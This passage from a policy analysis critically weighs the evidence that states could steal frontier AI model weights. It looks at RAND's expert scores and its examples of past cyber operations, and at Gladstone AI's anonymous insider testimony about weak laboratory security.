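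The defence is weaker at SL4 and SL5, where measures such as isolated networks and restricted access seriously slow down research. RAND reports that the measures most harmful to productivity and collaboration were the most controversial among its experts. Before adopting one, a company needs to know whether an attack has a 25 or a 75 per cent chance of succeeding, and how much the new measure would reduce that chance. The experts disagreed most on these questions. RAND's reasons for suspecting an underestimate justify some extra caution, but they do not narrow the range.

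The scores are even less suitable for forecasting a theft. Murray and colleagues had ranges for every estimate and a model of how the steps fit together, but they still advised against using their exact numbers for decisions. To turn RAND's table into a forecast, someone would have to replace the average company with a real laboratory, estimate the chance of success at each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and include the chance that a state attempts the theft.

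## What do the past operations cited by RAND show about AI weights?

In addition to expert opinion, RAND cites examples of each of the 38 attack vectors in an appendix to its report. Many are real break-ins at companies and government agencies, and on this evidence RAND calls the vectors "not merely theoretical". None of the examples is a state's theft of AI weights, so they support RAND's claim only by analogy. The reasoning is that states have broken into Google and the Pentagon, so they could presumably break into an AI laboratory too.

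### How an attack vector got onto the list

RAND gathered candidate methods from published work and from the people it interviewed, then looked for evidence that someone had used each one successfully on a real system. A method could qualify in any of three ways:

- RAND found evidence of a successful real attack.
- Most of the experts who commented on the method thought it was "nascent but likely". Several of the AI-specific methods got in this way.
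- Several experts testified that real attacks had taken place but that the evidence was not public. RAND used this route for a small number of advanced methods that some states use.

A vector met the first test if it had succeeded even once against any digital system. The second test is hard to assess because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so a "majority" might be three people out of five. The third requires trusting people RAND does not identify. RAND also doesn't say which test each vector met, so readers have to guess from the examples.

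Those examples vary a great deal. RAND's best example of model extraction is an academic experiment in which researchers recovered one part of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. RAND's experts rated such attacks anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. All four examples of breaking into protected hardware are technical demonstrations, including one by hobbyists who open the chips of old arcade machines to preserve the games. Such work shows that a technique is physically possible. Intelligence agencies may well use it, but the examples don't show that they have.

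RAND's only example of an armed break-in is a 2007 robbery in Chicago, when masked thieves overpowered a guard at a data centre and took servers worth thousands of dollars. Yet RAND gives amateurs, professional criminals and crime syndicates the lowest possible score for armed break-ins. This is consistent with the robbery, because stealing servers to sell is much easier than stealing a particular file from them. For the same reason, the robbery is weak evidence that anyone could get weights this way.

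RAND uses the best-known operations to support more than one vector: three each for SolarWinds and Stuxnet, and two each for the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management and the Crypto AG affair. This is reasonable, since a large operation combines several methods, but the appendix therefore contains fewer independent cases than examples.

### Six operations and how closely they fit

The table below lists six of the most famous operations in the appendix, starting with those whose targets were most like an AI laboratory.

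| Operation | When | Who did it | What the attackers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora | 2009 | Hackers in China, probably working for the state | Intellectual property from Google and other companies |
| Storm-0558 | 2023 | A group that Microsoft linked to China | Email from 22 organisations |
| SolarWinds | 2019–2020 | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Email, documents and login certificates from more than 200 organisations |
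| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | 2014–2015 | Hackers linked to the Chinese state | Background-check records on 21.5 million people |
| Stuxnet | About 2007–2010 | Almost certainly the United States and Israel | Nothing of note: the aim was sabotage |
| Crypto AG | 1970–2018 | The CIA and, until the 1990s, German intelligence | The ability to read dozens of governments' secret messages |

The attackers in Operation Aurora targeted Google, a rich software company with excellent engineers, and wanted the technology behind its products. Google announced the intrusion in January 2010 and traced it to China, whose government denied involvement. The New York Times later reported that the hackers had taken source code for Google's login system. Source code is much easier to steal than weights because it is small and many engineers need their own copy. The case is also evidence about Google's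 defences in 2009, before the company rebuilt its internal network and stopped trusting users just because they were inside it. RAND now includes a basic form of this approach, called zero trust, at SL1.

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a group that obtained one of the company's cryptographic keys and used it to forge logins to other organisations' email. The US State and Commerce Departments were among the victims. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the intrusion and concluded in spring 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented it, and that the company still did not know how the group had got the key.

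This case matters for AI because laboratories rent much of their computing from Microsoft and a few other cloud companies. At SL1, RAND expects a laboratory to keep its weights mainly with a standard cloud provider, so a provider's mistake could expose a laboratory that had made none itself. However, a laboratory can block downloads of its full weights because almost nobody needs them, whereas an email service has to let people read their mail from anywhere.

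In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Rodriguez asked Nevo for the most sophisticated or surprising breach he was free to discuss, and Nevo chose SolarWinds. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, also attributed the breach to Russia's foreign intelligence service in his testimony to Congress, *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (2024). The attackers tampered with an update to widely used network software, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. They then chose more than 200 of these, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and ran each intrusion by hand. Nevo said they had access for about 14 months before anyone noticed.

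Nevo said that the attackers copied very large amounts of information but that the public does not fully know what it contained. He also warned against exaggerating the theft, since the attackers got some of the Pentagon's documents, not all of them. That is still a success for a spy, because each document has some value without the rest. Weights may be different, because a third of a model's files doesn't give a thief a model that works a third as well. RAND leaves open whether part of the weights would be useful at all.

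The length of the operation, however, would make stealing weights easier. RAND puts the size of leading models in the terabytes. Someone with 14 months could copy one terabyte at about 2.3 gigabytes a day, roughly the size of a long film, and a company that regularly handles large files might not notice. Copying it in a single eight-hour night would take a steady 280 megabits per second, which is easier to spot. The size of the weights therefore protects them only if the laboratory monitors or limits outgoing data, or finds intruders quickly.

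The OPM breach was an enormous theft from a poorly defended target, and a House of Representatives committee documented it at length in 2016. RAND attributes the breach in one place to tricking staff and in another to a login stolen from a contractor, citing the same magazine article both times. OPM had not required its staff to use multifactor login on its major systems, a requirement that RAND counts among the basic measures of SL1. The breach shows that a state will take a whole database when it can, but it is weak evidence of what a state could steal from a laboratory with defences at SL2 or SL3.

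The Stuxnet malware damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security companies took the code apart after it spread beyond the plant, so how it worked is very well documented. How it got in is less certain, because no government has acknowledged the operation and the account that RAND cites, in which a mechanic working for the attackers carried it in, comes from journalists' anonymous sources. The operation is good evidence that cutting a network off from the internet does not make it safe, which matters because RAND relies on isolation at SL5. But stealing weights would mean getting data out of a network rather than into one, and the data would be about two million times larger than Stuxnet, which was about half a megabyte.

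Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and had it weaken its products. Journalists published the story in 2020 from the CIA's own internal history, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main points. Like Crypto AG's customers, an AI laboratory depends on suppliers whose loyalty it cannot check. However, the two agencies only had to intercept messages that the customers were already sending, without removing anything from their premises, and they needed years of ownership before the scheme produced its full results.

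Two lesser-known entries in the appendix resemble an AI laboratory's situation more closely than most of these six. In 2023 Microsoft revealed that its own AI researchers had accidentally left 38 terabytes of internal data open to outsiders, including backups of employees' computers. No one has shown that a thief took any of it. The other entry concerns Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into Microsoft, Samsung and the chipmaker Nvidia. The group claimed to have copied about a terabyte from Nvidia. If that is true, people with far fewer resources than a state copied as much data from a leading technology company as a model's weights might take up.

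### Citations that do not hold up

RAND lists badBIOS among the malware that can communicate across an air gap, the physical separation between an isolated computer and any outside network. In 2013 Dragos Ruiu, a respected security researcher, reported that badBIOS was passing between his machines and might be using inaudible sound. Other specialists examined the files he shared and found nothing unusual. Nobody has since produced a sample, so RAND should have called it an unconfirmed report.

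Computers can communicate by sound, but slowly. In 2013, researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute made laptops exchange data this way at about 20 bits per second. At that speed, one terabyte would take more than 12,000 years to send, but a 256-bit key that unlocks encrypted weights would take 13 seconds. RAND likewise says that side-channel attacks in general would be used to steal a key, because the weights themselves are too large. RAND also cites a survey by the security company ESET, so its case against isolated networks doesn't depend on badBIOS. The survey found 17 sets of malware that had used USB devices to reach such networks over 15 years, all of them probably the work of states.

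The alleged Chinese hardware implants matter more, because laboratories buy so much equipment. RAND writes that Chinese attacks on hardware "allegedly" give access to the servers of top American companies. The best-known allegation came in 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made by Supermicro and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it in detail, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. There is better evidence that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has done something similar, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe its staff intercepting network equipment in transit to modify it. RAND is therefore right to list the method, although the accusation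 against China remains unproven.

RAND offers two precedents for a military takeover. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. But they were the country's own soldiers, and they wanted to cut off the internet. The equivalent for an American laboratory would be a raid by the US Army, whereas most of RAND's analysis concerns a foreign state acting in secret.

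The other precedent is Russia's seizure of a Ukrainian nuclear power station in 2022. A foreign army did take the plant, but during a full-scale invasion across a land border. The plant also couldn't be moved, whereas a laboratory's staff could wipe the weights, or the keys to them, before soldiers got inside. The examples are poor, but RAND doesn't rely on them much. It says only that attacks on laboratories might follow if models became strategically important, and it gives military takeover a low score even for the most capable states.

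RAND's entries on spies who get themselves hired contain smaller errors. RAND puts Kim Philby, the British officer who spied for the Soviet Union, in MI5, but he made his career in MI6. His case still supports RAND's point, since Soviet intelligence recruited him years before he joined MI6. RAND also includes Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer whom US customs officers stopped at a Chicago airport in 2007 with more than a thousand Motorola documents. A judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of doing so for the Chinese government, so her case doesn't show that a state had placed her at the company.

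### Where the figures on state cyber forces come from

To show how much states invest in hacking, RAND gives several figures. All of them are weaker than they look.

RAND writes that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The number comes from a good source, a secret budget document that Snowden gave to The Washington Post. But the Post called the operations "offensive" in its headline, and RAND omits that word. In official American usage, an offensive operation is meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or machines, and spying is a separate activity. The 231 operations are therefore closer to Stuxnet than to a theft of weights, and the agencies could have carried out far more thefts that year.

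RAND says the Defense Department "allocated" at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. Its source is a March 2019 article about the department's budget request, which Congress had not yet decided on. The request also covered defending the Pentagon's own networks, so only part of the money was for attacks. For North Korea, RAND reports alleged spending of $400 million to $800 million a year, based on a BBC interview with a defector who put the spending at 10 to 20 per cent of the military budget.

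RAND says Wray "implied" that China has more than 175,000 hackers, but he gave Congress only a ratio. According to Semafor's *Chinese hackers outnumber FBI agents by at least 50 to 1*, he said in April 2023 that if all the FBI's cyber agents and intelligence analysts worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber its cyber personnel "by at least 50 to 1". RAND must have assumed that the FBI had 3,500 cyber staff to get 175,000 from this ratio.

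That number is hard to confirm. The Cipher Brief's *Targeting FBI Budget Makes Us More Vulnerable on Cyber* reports that the head of the FBI's cyber division had told Congress the bureau had "more than 800 cyber-trained agents". Multiplying 800 by 50 gives 40,000. To reach 3,500, the FBI would also need 2,700 analysts working on cyber cases. The FBI's *FY 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) covers only 3,337 intelligence analysts for everything the bureau does, from terrorism to organised crime, so four-fifths of them would have to work on cyber cases.

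The total is more plausible if Wray was also counting support staff. According to The Record's *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*, only 39 of the 192 cyber posts the FBI requested at that hearing were for agents or analysts. The following year's budget request does not clarify whether he was counting support staff, because it refers readers to a classified addendum for its cyber item.

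Wray also didn't say who counts as a Chinese hacker. The term could cover only government employees, or it could include contractors and criminals who sometimes work for the state. He gave the ratio in April 2023 while asking Congress for more money, and his budget statement of April 2024 repeats "at least 50 to 1". The ratio is best read as a rough statement that China's programme is very large.

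The exact number of hackers hardly matters for RAND's purposes. A hundred simultaneous OC4 operations, with about a hundred people each, would need about 10,000 people, and an OC5 operation needs about 1,000. Even 40,000 hackers would be more than enough for both if a reasonable share of them had the necessary skill, which a headcount doesn't measure.

### What follows from a past success

RAND never sets out its argument from past cases as a series of steps, but it needs something like these four premises:

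1. States have broken into organisations whose defences were at least as good as a frontier laboratory's.
2. The methods they used would also work on a laboratory.
3. Getting weights out would not be much harder than getting out what they took before.
4. A state that wanted weights would make a similar effort to get them.

If all four premises are true, a state could steal a laboratory's weights. The cases of Google and Microsoft make the first premise plausible, though confirming it would require knowing how good the laboratories' defences were. There is also good reason to think the same methods would work against laboratories, which use the same cloud services and office software as everyone else and employ people whom an outsider can trick or bribe. Nevo told Rodriguez that machine learning software was "shockingly insecure" even compared with other software. Developers were rushing products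 to market, and the documentation for some widely used tools warned against using them where security mattered.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to getting the weights out. None of the six operations involved removing a specific file of a terabyte or more that the owner was trying to keep in one place. The calculation for a 14-month intrusion suggests that size alone wouldn't stop a patient thief, but a laboratory with strict limits on outgoing data would differ from all six targets. The operations also show that states will spend years on a target they value highly, but they cannot show that weights are such a target.

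Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that a theft is possible, not how likely it is. RAND searched specifically for successful uses of each method, so its list leaves out failures. If a method has ten known successes, its success rate is 83 per cent if attackers tried it 12 times, but 1 per cent if they tried it 1,000 times. Counting secret operations would add both successes and failures, because agencies hide both. RAND is therefore right that public cases understate how often states attack, but it doesn't follow that they understate how often an attack works.

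Estimating a rate also requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. In the SolarWinds operation, 18,000 organisations installed the tampered update, and the attackers went on to exploit just over 200 of them, or about 1 per cent. But the attackers chose their victims, so the risk may have been close to 100 per cent for an organisation they particularly wanted. Whether a laboratory should be compared with the 18,000 or the 200 depends on what the attacker wants, which can't be learned by counting past cases.

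RAND could reply that a defender doesn't need a rate, because someone planning for the worst only needs to know what an enemy can do. This reply is strong where a loss would be severe and permanent, and a laboratory can't recall stolen weights. Past rates are also a poor guide to what an intelligent opponent will do. If a laboratory neglects a method because attackers rarely use it, that method becomes more attractive to them.

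But a laboratory can't decide how much to spend on defences, or which to buy, just from knowing that an attack is possible. Military takeover and phishing are both possible, and no laboratory can prepare equally for every attack on a list of 38. Suppose a set of weights cost $200 million to produce and a package of defences costs $10 million. Considering only the training cost, the package is worth buying if it cuts the chance of theft by more than five percentage points. If a theft would do $20 billion of damage to the public, a cut of 0.05 points is enough. A planner who expects a theft to be catastrophic can therefore use very rough probabilities, while one who is protecting a commercial asset needs better ones. Neither planner can learn from the past operations how much a given defence would reduce the risk.

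### Could a thief use stolen weights?

Some scholars of espionage doubt that stealing technology helps a state as much as people fear. Jon Lindsay, an American political scientist, made this case about Chinese hacking in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015). He argued that much of the value of stolen files is lost as the thief's organisation tries to find the useful ones among a huge number, pass them to people who understand them, and turn what they learn into a competitive product.

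The documents Snowden leaked suggest that this problem affects even the best-equipped agencies. They describe an NSA programme that had planted its software on 68,975 machines by 2011. With a staff of 1,870, the programme was making full use of only 8,448 of those machines, about one in eight.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli took the argument further in their 2019 paper on weapons, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships fairly quickly because its shipyards and steelworks could already do most of the work. Modern fighter jets are much more complex, and building one takes specialised suppliers and a lot of practical know-how that engineers never write down. Gilli and Gilli argued that China still struggled to match the F-22, particularly its engines, despite years of access to stolen American designs.

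Most of this does not apply to someone who only wants to *run* a stolen model. A blueprint is instructions for making something, while weights are the finished product. A stolen copy is identical to the original and can be duplicated for free, and nobody has to read through it to find the valuable part. The thief still needs chips, the model's architecture and some engineers, but these are ordinary requirements for any state with an AI industry. Many companies and hobbyists already run models with published weights, though they have an advantage over a thief because the developer usually supplies the architecture and working software as well.

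The difficulties return when the thief has larger plans. To serve millions of users cheaply, a state would need large data centres and engineering techniques for running the model fast, which are not in the weights. Lindsay's argument applies to a ministry or an army that wants to change how it works, because it would have to reorganise its staff and data around the model, just as it would with one bought legally. A state that wanted to build the next model would face much the same problem as China's aircraft designers. It could study the stolen model and train others on its answers, but it would lack the original training data, the record of failed experiments and the people who learned from them. Nevo's suggestion that a theft might be worth years of progress is therefore more plausible for a state that wants to use the best current model than for one that wants to overtake the laboratory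 that made it.

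## What did Gladstone AI learn from unnamed laboratory staff?

Gladstone's evidence about security inside AI laboratories came from people who worked in them. The operations in RAND's appendix reveal little about this, since they show what states have done to other targets. Some laboratory staff told Gladstone that their employers could not keep out a determined state, and Gladstone's harsher claims rely largely on these accounts. The accounts are better evidence of weak security than of theft. Neither the summary of Gladstone's 2024 plan nor its 2025 report quotes anyone who claims to have seen a state take a model's weights.

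### Whom the interviewers spoke to

Harris and colleagues do not say how many of their at least 200 interviewees were "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier laboratories. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, the laboratory staff came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, among others.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, explained in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* how the company chose its interviewees. He said it already knew who the field's main contributors were and had spoken to many of them. It tried to reach every informed group, including laboratory leaders, sceptics about AI risk and worried researchers. At the top laboratories, it spoke to executives, policy staff, safety researchers and the teams that make models more capable. It also held workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass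 destruction looked for faults in its analysis.

This is a reasonable way to discover the range of opinion in a field, but it cannot show how common each opinion is, because the interviewers spoke to people they knew or who came to them. RAND's panel had the same weakness, but RAND reported that 14 of its 32 experts worked at frontier companies, and it printed its questions. The summary by Harris and colleagues does not include such a count, the questions or a description of how they recorded the answers.

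Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, wrote in a Twitter thread that the team had spoken to individual technical researchers as well as policy staff and leaders, and that many of the researchers came forward on condition of anonymity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the thread in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). Harris added that in December 2023 the team "quietly polled a handful" of researchers on the chance that AI would set the world on a path to catastrophe during 2024. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent. The poll shows how informal the team's work could be, though it was not about theft.

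Mowshowitz mostly believed Gladstone's picture of the laboratories but thought the plan would fail to convince an informed sceptic. He called Gladstone's stories about laboratories losing control of their models "anecdata", since they came from three people out of about two hundred. A sceptic could assume that the three were the most worried, each describing their biggest worry. He wanted to know what percentage of those interviewed thought their laboratory was unprepared. Gladstone thanked him in the comments and corrected his reading of its proposed limits on computing power, but did not give a percentage.

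### Where the claim of theft comes from

The summary's one sentence about stolen AI systems cites *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, which the same three authors wrote in 2023. The cited section is titled "Notable players, their products and capabilities", which suggests company profiles more than a study of security. Twelve of the fourteen bibliography entries include a web address, but the two for this survey do not, and the summary gives no other way to find it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the warning is based on a document, an interview or the authors' own reasoning.

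Researchers often cite their own earlier work, but such a citation is only as strong as the evidence in that work. The survey dates from the period of the interviews, so it may draw on the same conversations. Counting the survey and the plan as two sources risks circular reporting, in which one source looks like several because later documents repeat it.

The full plan went further than the summary. TIME quoted a sentence from it saying that, in the "private judgment of many of their own technical staff", security at many laboratories could not withstand a sustained effort by a sophisticated attacker to steal their intellectual property. In the next sentence, the authors concluded that attempts to copy models would probably succeed, "if they have not already", unless the laboratories received direct government support. The staff judgment reported in March 2024 therefore concerned only weak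 security, and the authors did not claim to know of a theft.

Their later statements were stronger. In June 2024 Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that what American laboratories were developing was "just being stolen on a routine basis". He did not say whether he meant weights, research ideas or something else. In April 2025, in *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) looked back on their work from 2022 to early 2024 and wrote that laboratory insiders had described the weights of leading models as "being regularly stolen by nation-state actors".

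If insiders had said this before the authors finished the 2024 plan, "if they have not already" was a strangely weak way to put it. The brothers may have held the claim back to protect a source. Or the insiders may have voiced a suspicion that was later retold as fact. The 2025 report names no laboratory, model or date for these thefts and does not explain how the insiders knew. The page with the claim links to the Washington Times article, but only the Harris brothers allege theft in it.

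In a footnote, Harris and Harris argue that later public cases proved the insiders right. They mention Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, and the group that obtained Microsoft's cryptographic key. These cases support the general point that American technology companies attract Chinese spies and thieves, but none of them involved the theft of a model's weights.

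### What the anecdotes describe

The best-known story comes from Jeremie Harris, who told The Washington Times that laboratory staff were taking their laptops "down the street to the nearest Starbucks" and working there. He did not say whether he had seen this himself, so the story may be second-hand.

The newspaper acknowledged that working in a café is normal in American technology companies. The practice matters for theft if the laptop holds the weights or a login that can reach them, and Harris mentioned neither. Gladstone also heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. The article presents this second-hand account as a danger of losing control of the AI. A laptop lacks the memory and computing power to run a leading model, so any models running on the laptops themselves were probably small.

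Edouard Harris told the newspaper that a security official at one laboratory was not worried about Chinese theft, on the grounds that no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared. Harris heard this from an insider, who "relayed a conversation" between the official and an AI worker. Harris's account is second-hand if the insider was that worker, or third-hand if the insider had only heard about the conversation.

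The official's argument is poor, because a thief has good reason to hide what it has stolen. But the official may have had other grounds for confidence, such as clean access records, that people left out when retelling the story. Jeremie Harris then described the argument as a general "idea", and the newspaper attributed it to "leading labs", but this one conversation was the only example either of them gave.

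In a third anecdote, from Edouard Harris's thread, staff at one laboratory "apparently" joked that their poor security did more for America's adversaries than the adversaries did for themselves. In the 2025 version, a researcher told the brothers that colleagues called their employer "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were "probably" seeing everything. If this is the same joke, it is second-hand evidence of what staff thought of their security. The word "probably" suggests that those telling it did not know of any spying.

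The Harrises' best first-hand evidence has received much less attention. Harris and Harris write that people were telling them about laboratories' private training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with no official role. This is good evidence that staff talked too freely, but it is little evidence about the theft of weights, which nobody can pass on in conversation.

### What the 2025 report added

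For their 2025 report, the brothers spent another year interviewing more than a hundred specialists, including former intelligence officers, special forces soldiers and people who had run hacking operations for states. Most are again anonymous. The main improvement was a site visit in November 2024, when the brothers toured a data centre used for AI with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel.

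One of the soldiers estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. When the authors asked the site's security lead how long repairs would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." This is stronger evidence than anything in the 2024 anecdotes because it comes from someone with experience of such attacks and someone who knew the building. However, it is evidence about sabotage, not theft, since disabling a data centre does not give an attacker the weights.

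Harris and Harris also watched a live demonstration in which an attacker worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption. RAND already considered a model's architecture hard to keep secret. But Harris and Harris also say that some states can plausibly extract the weights themselves through leaked signals, whereas RAND expected attackers to use such methods only to steal a key. This would be an important correction to RAND's view if the Harrises could support it, but they blacked out the preceding passage, which may contain their reasons.

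The most useful testimony on theft comes from a former OpenAI researcher, who described two security flaws. One gave users access that could extend to the weights of the company's most valuable model. Internal testers had found the other and logged it in the company's records and on Slack. The researcher believed it would have let any employee copy weights from the servers undetected. He said that security teams and management knew about both flaws but left them unaddressed for months, and that he did not know whether they had since been fixed.

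The authors add that if news of the flaws had reached them, China probably knew too. That doesn't follow, because the researcher chose to speak to two people advising the US government and might never have told a Chinese spy.

The report's boldest claim is that all the frontier laboratories "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or hackers inside them. The body of the report attributes this assessment to one former defence official with experience in counterintelligence, who added that legislators would push for much tighter controls if they understood the danger. The report also quotes a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, who made almost the same remark about legislators and one unnamed laboratory. The two descriptions may well refer to the same man, but because the sources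 are anonymous, readers can't tell and could easily count him twice.

Gladstone AI sometimes acknowledges the limits of what it knows. It recommends assuming that the Chinese government has all the laboratories' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to Chinese companies, but says in a footnote that it has "no specific information" about which companies. It also reports a former OpenAI researcher's view that OpenAI's leaders know China has probably penetrated the company. He calls this a guess and says he has no direct knowledge of what the leaders think.

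The brothers told TIME about one actual theft. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they had learned from national security officials and data centre operators of an attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. The account is second-hand at best and does not identify the company, the thief or the date. "Intellectual property" could also mean many things besides weights.

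### Four tests for anonymous testimony

Courts, journalists and intelligence analysts all use anonymous or second-hand information. Its value depends on whether the speaker had direct access to the facts, what the speaker risked by talking, whether independent sources agree, and whether the account contains details someone could check.

| Account | How it reached Gladstone | Did the source see it directly? | Could an auditor check it? |
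|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working in cafés | Not stated | Not stated | No: no laboratory or date |
| The security official's reasoning | Second-hand or third-hand | Only if the insider took part in the conversation | No: no laboratory or date |
| The "leading Chinese AI lab" joke | Second-hand | Heard the joke, but claimed no knowledge of spying | No |
| Weights "regularly stolen" | Second-hand at best | Not stated | No: no laboratory, model or date |
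| Two flaws at OpenAI | Second-hand; third-hand for the flaw that testers found | Not stated for one flaw; the other was in internal records | Yes, from OpenAI's records |
| All laboratories penetrated | From one former official | Not stated | Only with secret intelligence or a thorough search |

Whether a source has *direct access* depends on the question. A researcher can know from daily work whether an ordinary account opens the folder with the weights, or whether anyone checks bags at the door, but is unlikely to know whether a foreign intelligence service has broken in. Finding that out takes access records, specialist tools and often a government warning, and few researchers see any of these. Laboratory staff can therefore give good evidence about weak defences, but usually not about theft. Former intelligence officers could give good evidence about theft only if they had worked on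 the cases in question, and Gladstone doesn't say whether they had.

The risk to the speaker is a reason to believe Gladstone's sources, since people rarely endanger a well-paid job to pass on something they don't believe. But that risk is evidence of sincerity, not accuracy, and a promise of anonymity weakens the evidence by reducing the risk.

The best candidate for independent agreement in 2024 was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who criticised laboratory security under his own name. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he warned that on the current path even North Korea would be able to steal the weights. His complaint matches what Gladstone heard, but because Gladstone's sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether any public critic is confirming their accounts or was one of the sources. The laboratories' staff also belong to a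 small social world where the same rumours circulate. Harris and Harris themselves call the Silicon Valley "gossip mill" a "surprisingly reliable source of information" about coming developments in AI. If several staff repeat the same rumour, their agreement does not independently confirm it.

Only the account of the OpenAI flaws includes details that someone could check. An auditor with access to the company's records could look for the testers' report and see when they filed it and when anyone acted on it. The café story contains no comparable details. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier applied a similar standard to a Reuters report in which anonymous sources described hidden radios in Chinese solar power equipment. He called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named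 sources. Reuters could not establish how many devices its sources had examined, and Gladstone's readers similarly don't know how many laboratory staff it interviewed.

### The case for and against anonymity

Laboratory staff had good reasons to hide their names. Jeremie Harris told TIME that many feared losing their influence over future decisions if they spoke out publicly. One former researcher later told Harris and Harris that laboratories were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Employees may also have signed agreements not to disclose company information or criticise their employer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has documented 22 cases of insiders speaking up at AI and large technology companies, 16 of them anonymously.

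American law gave these employees little protection. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that existing law leaves a significant gap for employees who report a danger to public safety but cannot show that their employer has broken a law. A laboratory with weak defences against spies may not be breaking any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, specifically covers reports of security flaws that could let a foreign country steal model weights. Its drafters evidently thought that such reports were valuable and that the people who make them needed protection.

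The main problem with anonymity is that readers cannot judge how the investigators selected their sources. Jeremie Harris described his project to TIME as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations were on a safe course, so satisfied employees had less reason to use it. In June 2024, when a group of OpenAI whistleblowers went public, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most of the company's employees seemed content.

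Suppose a laboratory has 400 technical staff and 5 per cent of them are alarmed about security. If half of those 20 people come forward, an investigator will have ten accounts that agree with one another, even though 95 per cent of the staff are not alarmed. Harris had an answer to this kind of objection, telling TIME that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned and in many cases the most knowledgeable. If so, the ten may be right, and the 380 who are not alarmed may never have looked into the risks.

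The objection about selection is strongest against claims about opinion. An investigator who says that "many" staff think security is inadequate needs to know how many were asked and how many disagreed. But an employee who has found an unlocked server is right about it even if every colleague is satisfied with security. Selection therefore weakens the 2024 plan's statement about staff opinion far more than it weakens the former researcher's account of the two flaws at OpenAI.

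Anonymity also denied the laboratories a proper chance to reply. Gladstone refused to link problems to particular companies, so none of them could produce records to show that a story was false or out of date, and careful laboratories came under the same suspicion as careless ones. Gladstone could have reduced this problem without exposing anyone by publishing how many laboratory staff it interviewed, how many laboratories they worked for, and how many had personally seen a flaw that would let someone copy weights.

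### How the laboratories, officials and critics responded

The little that the laboratories said neither confirms nor refutes the anecdotes. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately answer TIME's questions in March 2024. In June, Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it took security seriously and that safety had always been central to its work, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The newspaper also reported that Google DeepMind had told members of Congress in 2023 that it was rethinking what it published because of how China might use the material.

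OpenAI was more specific in 2025, when Gladstone's report named it. A spokesperson told Perrigo that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to", but that they appeared outdated and did not reflect the company's current practices. The spokesperson did not deny that the flaws had existed, and the statement is compatible with Gladstone's findings. Several researchers had told the brothers that security at the laboratories had improved somewhat over the previous year, though not enough to stop a state.

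The State Department did not respond to several requests from TIME about the plan it had paid for. It later told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might use, and that people in the field disagreed about the nature and urgency of the risks. It took no position on what the laboratory staff had said.

Most outside critics in 2024 focused on other parts of the plan. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, found "a lot of hype" in it but also many real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, doubted that the government would ever adopt the proposed ban on the largest training runs. Neither man's published comments discussed Gladstone's evidence for its claims about security.

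When TIME asked Allen about the 2025 report, he agreed that American AI companies were badly outmatched. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already reached Nvidia's intellectual property and that Chinese intelligence was far more capable than those gangs. His opinion is independent, but he argued from past break-ins, as RAND had, and his argument doesn't confirm anything Gladstone's sources said.

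Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, testified to the US Senate in April 2026 that American AI companies were vulnerable to hackers and insiders, who could give Chinese companies access to their models and research (Toner, 2026). She also warned against making policy on the assumption that China's progress rests solely on theft, because its scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative". Edouard Harris told The Washington Times in 2024 that America had no lead in AI because others kept stealing its work. By 2025, he and his brother also described Chinese laboratories as "genuine contenders, even absent espionage".

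## What other evidence was there that laboratories were poorly protected?

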